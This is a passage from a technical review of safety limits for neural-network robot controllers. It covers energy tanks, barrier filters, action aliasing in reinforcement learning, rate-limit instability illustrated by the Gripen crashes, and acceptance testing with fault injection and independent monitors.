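Two other studies combine learned controllers with energy tanks in tasks with long contact. Huang and colleagues had a Franka arm slide a tool through a maze about a metre long, without a camera or map. One policy used probabilistic movement primitives (ProMP) to adjust a smooth trajectory for the whole movement, while the other chose a new velocity at every step. Both used the energy tank described above, with the same power limit.

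| Measure on the real robot | ProMP with tank | Step-by-step with tank |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89% | 60% |
| Force, 95th percentile | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
| Time above the power limit | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Progress in the time allowed (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Both policies had a tank, so the higher success rate is evidence that smooth trajectories help, not that the tank does. Huang and colleagues conclude that the tank reliably enforced the power limit, but measured power exceeded the limit 2.3 per cent of the time even with the better policy, or nearly half a second in a 20-second run. This is probably because the rule scales the commanded power, while the measured power is calculated from the force at the wrist, which also depends on friction and sudden contact. Measured power matters more than commanded power for the safety of a person in the robot's way.

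Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, also sent a Franka arm through a maze by touch. Their network chooses where the tool should move, up to 3 cm at a time, and the stiffness of the virtual spring that pulls it there, between 300 and 1,000 N/m. Raising the stiffness while the spring is stretched adds energy. At a stretch of 3 cm, an increase from 300 to 1,000 N/m raises the stored energy from 0.135 to 0.45 J.

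Their passivity layer gives the spring an energy budget of 6 J and lets it use that energy at no more than 0.5 W. When the budget runs out, the layer stops the stiffness from rising, so the arm stays under control instead of going limp. However, the rate limit scales down the damping torque along with the spring torque, which reduces some of the resistance that would slow the arm.

In simulation, a policy trained without energy limits completed the maze every time when the team didn't enforce those limits. When the team enforced them but left the layer off, the policy repeatedly broke the rate limit. With the layer on, none of the policies broke an energy limit, and success rates rose. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, because breaking a limit ends a run and the layer prevents such breaches. More importantly for safety, one policy still exceeded the 40 N force limit twice with the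 layer on.

The tests on the real arm were small. Three policies trained with energy limits each completed all three of their runs with the layer on. The policy trained without those limits failed one of its three runs by pressing too hard at a turn. Nine successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 28 per cent, so these runs cannot show that one kind of training is safer. The paper's text describes the policy in the failed run as passive because of the layer, but a caption describes its behaviour as non-passive. If the layer was on, the robot pressed too hard even though it was passive.

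### Pressing without moving

Like a power limit, a kinetic-energy barrier does not restrict the force that a stationary arm applies. When v is zero, the condition F × v ≤ αh holds for any force, so the arm could press on a trapped hand with 400 N while h stays at its maximum. The tank rule of Huang and colleagues does not restrict this force either, because the requested power is zero and the rule leaves the command unchanged.

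Zhang and colleagues note that no energy flows from their tank while the robot is stationary, even if the stiffness changes. An arm blocked 3 cm from its target could therefore stiffen and increase its push from 9 to 30 N without drawing on the tank. The tank would record the extra energy only when the hand slipped free and the arm began to move.

Adding the energy of the virtual spring to the barrier function closes part of this gap:

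h = E_max − ½mv² − ½Ke²

Here K is the joint's stiffness and e is the angle between the joint and its target. With K at 200 N·m per radian and E_max at 3.92 J, a blocked joint may be at most 0.198 radians from its target, which limits the torque to 40 N·m. That torque produces a force of 79 N on a hand half a metre from the joint, but 158 N at a quarter of a metre, which exceeds the 140 N limit for sustained contact. Doubling the stiffness would raise both forces by 41 per cent for the same energy. The arm therefore still needs a direct torque limit.

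Passivity has the same gap, because a passive robot can hold a hand against a table indefinitely. According to *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control*, engineers often consider passivity necessary for safety, but that does not make it sufficient. Zanella and colleagues write that passivity "must not be equated with contact safety", since it does not by itself limit the energy a particular contact could transfer to a person. *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems* (2021) treats passivity as a condition on the command and safety as a condition on the state, and enforces both in one filter.

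### Errors in the mass, the speed and the forces

An energy limit is only as accurate as the mass and speed used to calculate the energy. For a hand trapped against a table, E_max is 0.13 J, which allows a 4 kg arm to move at 0.26 m/s. If the true effective mass is 6 kg, the peak force at that speed is 171 N instead of 140 N. If the mass is right but the speed sensor reads 10 per cent low, the peak is 156 N. The designer can allow for both errors by using the largest plausible mass and adding the sensor's error to the measured speed.

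Forces missing from the model can do more damage. Suppose friction or gravity pushes the arm forward with 5 N more than the filter assumes, and the network keeps pushing as hard as the filter allows. The arm's speed then settles where

½mv² − E_max = 5v/α

With α at 5 per second, that speed is 0.61 m/s, more than twice the limit. With α at 50 per second, it is 0.28 m/s. A larger α makes the filter correct the excess more strongly, but the filter must then update more often, as the earlier example with a 20-millisecond interval showed. Running the filter at 1 kHz makes the larger value practical if the sensors and drive also respond quickly.

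Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analyse how barrier functions behave when the system model is slightly wrong. For the arm, if the missing force has a known bound, so does the extra energy, and the designer can lower E_max to compensate. With α at 50, setting E_max for 0.23 m/s would keep the arm at or below 0.26 m/s despite the extra 5 N. With α at 5, no positive limit would be low enough, because a 5 N error alone could take the arm to 0.5 m/s.

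## How limits affect training and stability

A limiter changes the machine that a network has to control. If the network commands 60 N·m and the elbow of the 4 kg arm receives 35 N·m, the arm responds less than it would to the full torque. The limit protects a hand in the arm's path, but it can also slow the network's learning, leave the network unsafe to run without the limiter, or make an unstable machine fall over.

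### Training with the limiter or adding it later

Developers can train a network without a limiter and add one before use, or keep the limiter on throughout training. Adding it later is simpler, and works well if the limiter rarely acts, as with the limits that Gupta derived from demonstrations. It works less well if, for example, the network has learned to brake with 70 N but the limiter allows only 30 N. A horizontal arm moving at 1.4 m/s then needs 13 cm to stop instead of 6 cm, so the network may start braking too late.

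Training with the limiter on lets the network learn how the limited arm responds. It also protects people and equipment while the network is still making mistakes. For a network that learns by imitation, the equivalent is to record the demonstrations with the limiter on. However, a limiter also hides the effects of bad outputs, so the network can't learn from them.

### Different outputs with the same effect

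In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many methods train an actor network, which chooses commands, together with a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. Training adjusts the actor's commands in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate.

Suppose the best elbow torque is 20 N·m, the limit is 35 N·m, and the reward is −(executed torque − 20)²:

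| Output (N·m) | Executed (N·m) | Reward | Change in reward per extra N·m of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | −100 | −20 |
| 34 | 34 | −196 | −28 |
| 40 | 35 | −225 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 35 | −225 | 0 |

At 34 N·m, the reward shows that a smaller output would be better, but at 40 N·m a slightly smaller output makes no difference, so the actor receives no signal to reduce it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

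With several joints, clipping may remove only part of the learning signal. If the network outputs 50 and 10 N·m for two joints with 35 N·m limits, it can still learn to adjust the second torque but not the first. If it outputs 50 N·m for both, it receives no signal for either. When a filter, such as a barrier filter, replaces a command with the closest safe one, it removes the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary of the safe commands.

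### The limiter as part of the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with such a filter. A developer can treat the filter as part of the environment, like the arm's motors. The critic then rates the actor's raw outputs and must learn from experience that 40 and 3,000 N·m have the same effect. The developer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then rates only safe commands, and the training software calculates how changing the raw output would change the filtered command.

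The team proved that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy, but the learning signals differ. When the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic's estimate would be flat beyond the limit, but a real critic's errors leave some slope that can still guide the actor. When the filter is part of the policy, the signal is also multiplied by the filter's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each raw output on each executed command. For the outputs of 50 and 10 N·m, its rows are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the first joint gets no signal, however accurate the critic is.

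The choice makes no difference for some algorithms, such as A2C, which chooses commands at random from a learned distribution and has a critic that rates situations instead of commands. Markgraf and colleagues proved that both approaches produce identical updates for such algorithms.

The theory was tested on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and managing a building's temperature and electricity cost. Each version was trained seven times. With A2C, treating the filter as part of the environment scored the same as putting it inside the policy, as the theory predicted. With TD3, which outputs a single definite command, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where putting it inside the policy was slightly better. Several runs with the filter inside the policy failed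 to converge.

The team then tried three remedies, all based on a penalty

h = w × ‖output − safe command‖²

where w is a weight that the developer chooses. With w at 0.1, an elbow output of 50 N·m incurs a penalty of 22.5, which falls to zero at the 35 N·m limit.

| Remedy | Where the filter is | How it uses the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Environment | Subtracts it from the reward, so the critic learns its long-term effect |
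| Per-sample loss | Policy | Adds it to the actor's training loss for the current command only |
| Penalty critic | Policy | Trains a second critic to estimate all future penalties |

The per-sample loss can only bring an output back to the limit, while the penalty critic can move it well inside the limit. With TD3, the penalty critic did better on the balancing and building tasks, where safety and performance mostly go together. The per-sample loss did better on the steering task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. On every task, at least one of the two methods matched or beat the reward penalty, but training with the filter inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as long.

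These comparisons used the best of four values of w for each method, so a developer who has to guess w may get worse results. On the pendulum, large values of w greatly reduced the score of the environment version. The analysis also leaves out PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), two widely used algorithms. For the 4 kg arm, treating the limiter as part of the environment and adding a small reward penalty is a reasonable starting point, because this works with ordinary training software.

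### When filtering costs no final performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a filter need not reduce the performance a network eventually reaches. The main conditions are:

- The filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks every command that would make failure unavoidable and leaves all other commands unchanged.
- The filter, the machine's behaviour and the reward rule do not change over time.
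- Every training run starts in a state from which the machine can stay safe.
- The reward is bounded.
- The same filter stays on when the network is in use.

Under these conditions, a policy that is close to optimal with the filter is equally close to the best policy that never fails. The comparison excludes unsafe policies, so the proof does not rule out a loss of performance from a torque limit. An arm allowed to strike a hand at 3 m/s can finish some tasks sooner than one limited to 1.4 m/s.

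Few practical filters are perfect. At 1.0 m/s, the barrier filter from the previous section, with α at 5 per second, allows a net force of 9.6 N, although a horizontal push of 70 N for one 20-millisecond step would bring the arm to only 1.35 m/s, below the 1.4 m/s limit. A network trained with that filter can learn the best behavior the filter allows but may still be slower than safety requires. The effect of an energy tank depends on how much energy is left, so the proof can cover it only if the tank's level counts as part of the machine's state. The network should therefore receive that level as an input.

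Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. The goal task also had pillars to avoid. One filter simulated the car following a fallback policy until it reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. This filter prevented every violation in five training runs on each task. Another used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations. With either filter, the final scores matched or exceeded those of two methods without a filter.

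The proof is about the end point of learning and assumes that the algorithm reaches it. Markgraf and colleagues also found that both ways of training have the same optimum, yet some of their runs never converged. The proof therefore doesn't show that a particular network will train well with a filter.

### Reliance on the limiter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a filter is on during training but off in use. They trained networks to steer a point around obstacles in simulation and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. Some networks also received a safety reward, which penalised commands that the filter would have changed.

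| Training method | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The network trained with only the filter became dependent on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a network trained without one, probably because the filter had prevented collisions during training, so the network was never penalized for them.

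Most of the improvement without a filter came from the safety reward. Adding the filter in training raised success only from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With random disturbances to the motion, the gain was larger, from 87.6 to 91.7 per cent. The filter also prevented violations during training, which would matter more on a real robot.

Yang and colleagues present the combined method as a way to deploy a controller without a filter. They demonstrated it on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles despite commands to walk into them, and climbed stairs 0.3 m high. In simulation, however, turning the filter off raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent. That rate may be acceptable where a failure means a stumble, but the method is not a substitute for a force limit near people.

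The intervention rate, the share of commands that the limiter changes, can help to detect reliance on the limiter, but it can mislead on its own. If the limit is 35 N·m and a network commands 36 N·m half the time, the intervention rate is 50 per cent, even though removing the limit would make little difference. Another network might need only one correction in 5,000 commands, or one every 100 seconds at 50 commands a second, but that correction might protect a hand. Developers should therefore also record the size of each correction and how close the arm was to a hazard.

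The most direct way to test whether a network relies on its limiter is to run the network in simulation with the limiter off, from the same starting states, and count the violations. In the *CBF-RL* tests, networks that relied on the filter had almost the same success rate as those that didn't while the filter was on, and the difference appeared only when it was turned off.

### Changing or losing the limiter

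Action aliasing makes it risky to loosen a limit after training. With the limit at 35 N·m, the network may have learned to output 60 N·m in some situations because that had the same effect as 35. If somebody raises the limit to 50 N·m, or the limiter fails, the torque in those situations will exceed 35 N·m for the first time. A penalty for exceeding the limit makes such outputs less likely. If the limiter fails, though, only an independent limit, such as a current limit in the drive, still bounds the torque.

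Tightening a limit can cause accidents too. At 1.4 m/s, cutting the elbow's torque limit from 35 to 25 N·m triples the descending arm's stopping distance to 39 cm. A network trained at the old limit would start braking too late, and any monitor that relies on the braking distance needs a new trigger point.

Developers should treat a change to the limiter as a change to the machine, and repeat the tests or retrain the network. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains systematically in simulation. The method first learns a cautious filter, then loosens it as the model of the machine improves. At each stage it retrains both the filter and the controller from scratch, so that neither gets stuck in behavior learned at the previous stage.

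### How a tight limit can make a robot fall

An unstable machine moves away from its balance point unless something pushes it back. A simple model is

dx/dt = ax + bu, with |u| ≤ U

where x is the distance from balance and u is the command. The constant a sets how fast the machine diverges, and b sets how strongly the command acts. When x is positive, the strongest correction is u = −U, which gives

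dx/dt = ax − bU

This is negative, meaning that the machine moves back towards balance, only if x is less than bU/a. The same argument applies on the other side, so recovery requires

|x| < bU/a

With a = 2, b = 1 and U = 10, the boundary is 5. Full correction returns the machine to balance from x = 4.9 in about two seconds, but from x = 5.1 it fails, and x doubles in about the same time. Training cannot move the boundary, because it depends only on the machine and the limit. Halving U to 5 moves the boundary to 2.5.

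Delay shrinks the region further. If the controller pushes at full strength in the wrong direction for 0.1 seconds before correcting itself, it can recover only from starting points below 3.2.

For a walking robot, x combines lean and speed. Suppose a 40 kg humanoid has its centre of mass 0.7 m above its ankles and balances without taking a step. If its ankles can supply 40 N·m in total, it can recover from a shove that gives its centre of mass a speed of up to 0.38 m/s. With a 20 N·m limit, it can recover only up to 0.19 m/s. The tighter limit would therefore make it fall after a 0.3 m/s shove, possibly onto the person the limit was meant to protect.

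The designer can keep the strict limit on the arms and allow more torque in the legs, or let the robot step and crouch to recover. If the legs also need a strict limit, the designer has to find the largest disturbance the robot can survive and keep it away from larger ones.

The 4 kg arm has a milder version of this problem when it points upwards from its joint. A 35 N·m motor can hold it at any angle, since gravity exerts at most 20 N·m. With a 15 N·m limit, the motor can hold the arm only within about 50° of vertical.

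Stein (2003) shows that limits on how fast a command can change have the same effect as limits on its size. In a simulation of the X-29, an unstable research aircraft, the controller handled small commands normally. With slightly larger ones, the control surfaces reached their maximum rate and the aircraft diverged.

### Wind-up

Many low-level loops add up past position errors to remove small, persistent ones. This running total (the integral) can keep growing while the output is at its limit, an effect called wind-up.

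Suppose somebody's hand blocks the elbow 0.2 radians from its target. The loop's stiffness of 100 N·m per radian contributes 20 N·m, and the integral grows by 20 N·m per second. After three seconds, the loop's output is 80 N·m, which the limiter reduces to 35. The network then moves the target to 0.2 radians on the other side of the joint's current position, to pull the arm away. The stiffness now contributes −20 N·m, but the integral still contributes 60, so the loop's output is 40 N·m towards the hand. The arm keeps pressing on the hand for the two seconds this output takes to fall to zero.

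The usual remedy is to stop the integral from growing while the output is at its limit. In the example, the integral would stop at 15 N·m. When the target moved, the loop would output −5 N·m and start to pull away immediately. *Design of Feedback Control Systems for Stable Plants with Saturating Actuators* (Kapasouris, Athans and Stein, 1988) describes a more general method for stable machines with several limited actuators. It adds a supervisor loop that leaves the controller unchanged when commands and disturbances are small.

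A network that outputs changes to a target can also cause wind-up if software keeps adding them to an unclipped total. The software should store the clipped total instead. A network that learns during operation may treat the effect of the limit as an error in its own model and adapt wrongly. *Software Enabled Control* describes pseudo-control hedging, which adjusts the commands given to an adaptive flight controller so that it does not react to errors caused by the limit. NASA's floating limiter paused learning at the edge of its window.

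### Chatter

Chatter is rapid switching at a limit. It can occur when a network repeatedly commands something that the limiter blocks. Suppose the network always pushes with 70 N, and a monitor replaces this with 70 N of braking whenever it measures the arm's speed at 1.4 m/s or more. If the monitor checks every 20 milliseconds, the arm can speed up from 1.39 to 1.74 m/s in one step and slow down again in the next. The motor then reverses at full torque fifty times a second, and the arm repeatedly exceeds the limit.

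A barrier function avoids chatter by tightening gradually. A monitor that switches between controllers can avoid it with hysteresis, a gap between its takeover and handback thresholds. Braslavsky and Middleton, in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control constraints*, use hysteresis to switch between a time-optimal controller and an ordinary one. Training with the filter on and a penalty for interventions also reduces chatter by discouraging the network from requesting forbidden commands.

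### Delay from rate limits

A rate limit can turn a fast, large command into a smaller and later one. Suppose the elbow's torque can change by 250 N·m per second and the network requests a smooth oscillation of ±20 N·m, five times a second. Following it exactly would require up to 628 N·m per second. The limited torque becomes a triangular wave of ±12.5 N·m that lags the request by about 51°, or 28 milliseconds. An oscillation of ±5 N·m at the same frequency passes through with no lag, so tests with small commands would not reveal the problem.

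Lag is dangerous in a feedback loop because it can delay corrections until they add to the motion instead of opposing it. Engineers measure a loop's tolerance to lag as its phase margin. According to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), the control system of an unstable fighter such as Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen typically has a phase margin of 45°. A lag of 51° at the frequency where that margin applies would exceed it.

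Rate limits also shrink the recoverable region. In the model above, suppose the command can change by 50 units per second and starts at 10 in the wrong direction. The command then needs 0.4 seconds to reach full correction, so the machine can recover only from starting points below 1.9, instead of below 5.

### The Gripen crashes

Two early Gripens, each flown by a human pilot with conventional control software, crashed in 1989 and 1993. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish investigation of the second crash, attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. In the 1989 crash, the pilot and the flight control system came to oppose each other, according to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*.

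The second crash happened during an air display over Stockholm. The pilot rolled out of a slow turn, and the aircraft rolled further than intended. As the pilot corrected, the control surfaces began moving at their maximum rate, and the delay between the stick and the aircraft's response grew. The pilot's corrections then added to an oscillation in roll and pitch. At one point, the pilot and the automatic stabilisation both pushed the nose up. The aircraft became uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after it began to leave the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt, but about fifteen people on the ground reported injuries.

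The aircraft had a warning for when its control surfaces were moving at their maximum rate. The developers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. The warning appeared only after control was lost.

Saab, the manufacturer, knew that large stick movements could push the aircraft beyond its limits, but judged that pilots would not fly that way. Statens haverikommission thought this reasonable but said the behaviour deserved deeper analysis. A similar assumption about a learned controller would be harder to defend, because a network may produce commands that no pilot would.

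Saab's simulations had shown that pilots had to work extremely hard to keep control once the wing control surfaces spent more than about 2 per cent of a task at their maximum rate. The simulator underestimated how often this might happen, because pilots moved the stick less in it than in real flight. On the investigators' measure of stick activity, one pilot scored 7 in the simulator and 24 in the air. An intervention rate measured in simulation may be too low for the same reason.

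Saab changed the software to deal with the delay. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson describe a rate limiter that compensates for the delay. Flight International reported that new filters restricted the effect of stick movements as the control surfaces approached their maximum rate, and removed the delay when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. An ordinary rate limiter does not remove this delay. If the network commands 30 N·m at the elbow and the torque has reached only 10 N·m when the network starts to lower its command, an ordinary limiter keeps increasing the torque until it meets the falling command, whereas a compensated limiter starts to reduce the torque at once.

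Making a controller respond more gently also reduces rate limiting, but Stein warns that this worsens performance, especially on unstable machines. Braslavsky and Middleton likewise find gentle control useful for stable machines but too sensitive for unstable ones.

Statens haverikommission also concluded that an unstable aircraft must always keep some control authority for stabilisation. On a humanoid, the designer could let the network use at most 25 of the ankles' 40 N·m and reserve the other 15 N·m for a conventional balance loop. The limit on how fast the torque can change should be divided in the same way, because the Gripen's control surfaces reached their maximum speed before they reached the end of their travel.

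## Testing the limits and judging the evidence

An acceptance test checks whether the finished machine stays within its limits. For the 4 kg arm, the tester first records the exact configuration: motors, power supply, tool, load, software versions and limit settings. Before the first run, the tester writes down the pass criteria, such as at most 280 N for the first peak in force on a trapped hand and 140 N for any force that remains. Testing starts in simulation, continues on the arm at a reduced supply voltage, and ends at full power. Instruments take the place of people throughout.

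### Worst-case commands in place of the network

A well-trained network seldom reaches the limits, so tests with the real network provide little evidence about them. The tester therefore replaces the network with a program that sends deliberately bad commands through the same interface, with the same permissions. The results then do not depend on the network's training.

| Command pattern | Weakness it can expose |
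|---|---|
| Full torque in one direction, held | Too much force on a blocked joint, or too much speed after free travel |
| Full reversal at top speed | Extra torque when the motor's own voltage adds to the supply |
| Many small steps in one direction | A limit on each command but not on the total, as on the 737 MAX |
| A slow ramp just inside the rate limit | A monitor that reacts only to sudden changes |
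| Alternating extremes at many frequencies | Vibration that builds up, or chatter at a limit |
| Full torque immediately after each monitor check | Too long an interval between checks |
| All joints pushing the tool the same way | Limits that hold for each joint but not for the whole arm |

Random commands are a poor substitute for these patterns. Suppose the worst case on a seven-joint arm needs ten successive commands, each setting every joint to a particular extreme. A program that picks extremes at random, 50 times a second, would produce that sequence about once in 750 billion years. A search program does much better by varying the commands in simulation and keeping the variations that raise the force or speed. The tester then replays the worst sequences on the arm. A violation may still be possible even if the search finds none.

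Electrical limits need the same kind of testing. The tester commands repeated hard stops and checks whether braking pushes the 48 V motor supply past 60 V. For a nerve stimulator, resistors of 1,000 and 10,000 ohms can stand in for the tissue. The tester commands the highest current and the longest phase, then adds up the measured current over time to get the charge, which must stay below 1.8 microcoulombs per phase on the 0.06 cm² contact. Finally, the tester disconnects the electrode and measures the highest voltage the stimulator can produce.

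### Injecting faults

The tester next adds faults, first one at a time and then together with the worst commands.

| Fault | How to inject it | Pass condition for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid number | Send "not a number" and infinity as torque commands | The monitor rejects them and the torque does not rise |
| Frozen sensor | Repeat the last encoder reading while the joint turns | The arm stops within the time the design allows |
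| Wrong mass | Grip a 2 kg load with the software's load setting at zero | Contact forces stay within their limits |
| Late messages | Delay, repeat and reorder commands, then release ten at once | The torque obeys the rate limit, and the arm stops if commands are too old |
| Loss of power | Cut the motor supply, the control supply and then both | The arm neither drops dangerously nor restarts by itself |
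| Crashed monitor | Halt the monitor's program | The arm reaches its safe state without the monitor |

A test for a frozen sensor has to freeze the reading while the arm is moving, because a constant reading is correct for an arm at rest. Suppose the arm has two encoders and stops when their readings differ by 0.02 radians. If one encoder freezes while a point half a metre from the joint is moving at 0.26 m/s, the difference reaches 0.02 radians after 38 milliseconds, during which the point travels 1 cm. If both channels read the same encoder, their readings never differ and the arm keeps moving.

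The 2 kg load shows how one wrong setting can use up a safety margin. Half a metre from the joint, its weight registers in a momentum observer as a 20 N outside force. If this false force points the opposite way to the push on a trapped hand, the 77 N threshold calculated earlier trips only when the push reaches 97 N. The force then grows by 40 N during the reaction time and overshoots by 10 per cent, reaching about 150 N instead of staying below 140 N.

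The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. NASA's method of repeating a manoeuvre and introducing the fault later each time also works for an arm's movement cycle. Power tests should include brief dips and the return of power as well as a clean cut. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that neither these power changes nor equivalent faults in a communication link lead to a hazardous situation.

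### Measuring force and pressure

ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, describes how to measure the forces and pressures in contacts between people and robots. The usual instrument has a force sensor behind a spring that imitates the stiffness of a body part, and a soft pad that imitates the tissue over it. Pressure-sensitive film or a grid of small sensors records how the force spreads. To simulate a trapped hand, the tester fixes an instrument with a 75 N/mm spring to the table and drives the robot arm into it.

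The sensor has to be fast because, in the collision model used earlier, a 4 kg arm presses on this spring for only 23 milliseconds before it rebounds. A sensor that takes a reading every 20 milliseconds could record only a fifth of the peak force. At 1,000 readings a second, the timing error is below 1 per cent.

Pressure measurements need fine spatial detail as well. If an edge puts 60 N on 0.25 cm² of skin, the pressure is 240 N/cm², above the lowest limit for the back of the hand, 190 N/cm². A 1 cm² sensor cell would average the force over its whole area and show only 60 N/cm².

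The tester then allows for the instrument's error. If the true force can exceed the reading by 5 per cent, the arm passes only with a peak reading below 267 N and a sustained reading below 133 N. Testing on a fixed instrument is stricter than necessary for a hand that can recoil. Under the collision model, a blow that produces 280 N on the instrument would produce about 101 N on a free hand.

Testing one contact point is not enough, because the effective mass, the distance from the joint and the braking time may each be worst in a different posture. The tester needs to measure in all three postures and use the highest reading, not the average. In Kirschner and colleagues' tests, one robot's peak force differed by 135 N between two positions.

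### Reaction time and the trigger threshold

When a safety function stops a push, the force keeps rising until the motor responds. The peak is

F_peak = F_trigger + r × t

where r is the rate at which the force rises and t is the reaction time. At 2,000 N per second and 20 milliseconds, r × t is the 40 N subtracted earlier, so the trigger must be at 100 N or lower to keep the force below 140 N, before any allowance for sensor error or mechanical overshoot.

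The reaction time runs from the moment the force passes the trigger to the moment the torque starts to fall. It might consist of 4 milliseconds waiting for the next sensor reading, 8 in a noise filter, 1 in calculation, 2 in sending the message and 5 in switching off the transistors. A tester can measure the total by pressing the arm against a force sensor and recording force and motor current on the same clock. Every extra millisecond adds 2 N to the peak force. If the measured times range from 14 to 26 milliseconds, the designer has to assume at least 26, which lowers the highest permissible trigger to 88 N.

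This calculation applies to a push that the motor builds up, not to the initial impact. When the arm strikes a trapped hand at 0.26 m/s, the force initially rises at 75,000 × 0.26 = 19,500 N per second and peaks after about 11 milliseconds. A function with a 20-millisecond reaction time acts too late to reduce that peak, so only a limit on speed or effective mass can reduce it.

### What the controller and the monitor share

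A monitor protects against a faulty controller only if the fault does not also affect the monitor. Suppose both use one encoder, and it slips by 0.2 radians. The controller then moves the arm to the wrong place, and the monitor calculates with the same wrong angle. An assessor can find such links by tracing both paths from sensor to motor and listing everything they have in common:

- **Sensors:** the encoder, camera or force sensor, and its cable and calibration.
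- **Processors:** the chip, its memory and its clock.
- **Power:** the supply, and the voltage at which each processor starts to make errors.
- **Software:** the operating system, libraries and files, including the one that states the arm's mass.

The tester makes each shared item fail and checks that the arm still reaches a safe state. A shared power supply, for example, is acceptable if losing it removes motor torque and closes the brakes, but not if a voltage dip can crash both processors while the motor still has power.

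Separate computers avoid many of these links, but they add weight, cost and power use. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put both parts on one chip. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, gives each part its own processor cores and memory. One virtual machine runs the neural network on Linux. The other runs the monitor and fallback controller, and is the only one with access to the motors.

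The team first used the design to balance a pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds, and switches to the fallback controller when the index reaches 1. The network regains control once the index falls below 0.1. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the fallback controller brought it back.

The monitor's own tasks fit easily into the time available. In 10,000 samples, the longest times for reading the sensors, exchanging data with the network, calculating the index and choosing a controller add up to about 13 microseconds. The complete loop through the network took up to 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available, a margin of less than 1 per cent. None of the samples overran, but if they are independent, the overrun rate could still be as high as one every 13 seconds on average, at 95 per cent confidence.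 The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, so an overrun should cause a handover instead of a fall.

The handover rule tests only the pendulum's present state, so it can't guarantee that the pendulum will stay recoverable. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left out this prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and they never saw the rule fail this way in their experiments. An acceptance test would have to provoke the failure by sending the worst command just before the pendulum reaches the region's boundary.

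Their second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor, measuring distances with a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. The team tested a true worst-case command by replacing the network's output with a constant speed near the rover's maximum of 3 m/s while it faced a wall. The zones in front of the rover where the monitor slowed or stopped it were large enough to prevent a collision. When somebody threw a cardboard box in the rover's path, the monitor issued a stop within one 100-millisecond scan.

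The evidence that the monitor protects the sides of the rover is weaker. The team made the side zones smaller to avoid false stops, reasoning that the network normally commands at most 1 m/s. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's output to as much as 2 m/s. The rover finished the course, and the monitor slowed it several times, but one successful run does not show that side zones designed for half that speed are large enough. The attack also used a channel that the team had built for it, so it did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. Three of the paper's seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

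The two virtual machines still share a chip, and on the rover the monitor and the network both depend on the laser scanner. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate detector for sensor faults but did not build one. For the 4 kg arm, a conventional torque limit in the drive would still work even if the whole chip failed.

### Monitoring with imprecise sensors

Even a working sensor has errors, and a monitor that ignores them can approve an unsafe state. Suppose the encoder on the elbow has a constant calibration error of up to 0.01 radians and a random error of up to 0.002 radians, and the monitor calculates speed from two readings 0.1 seconds apart. The calibration error is the same in both readings and cancels out, so the random errors alone make the speed half a metre from the joint uncertain by 0.02 m/s. To enforce a limit of 0.26 m/s, the monitor can wait to stop the arm until the measured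 speed reaches 0.24 m/s. If it treated the total errors of the two readings as unrelated, the calculated uncertainty would be 0.12 m/s, and it would have to stop the arm at a measured 0.14 m/s.

*Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues) uses a geometric shape called a zonotope to track shared errors like this one. The shape contains every state of the arm that is consistent with the measurements, and the monitor raises an alarm if any part of it crosses a limit. Each new measurement makes the shape more complex, so the monitor regularly replaces it with a simpler one that encloses it. The monitor therefore cannot miss a violation at the moments it checks, but the extra volume causes false alarms.

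The best simplification method varies as the arm moves, so the team trained a small neural network to choose among several that all enclose the original shape. A poor choice can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation, so the safety argument does not depend on the network. In a simulation of a five-joint arm, with the monitor running on a Raspberry Pi 5, switching methods this way produced fewer false alarms than using one method throughout.

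The guarantee holds only while the real errors stay within the stated bounds. A frozen encoder breaks that assumption, so the frozen-sensor test is still necessary. The simulated arm also produced only ten readings a second, and an arm moving at 0.26 m/s travels 2.6 cm between readings.

### Formal verification

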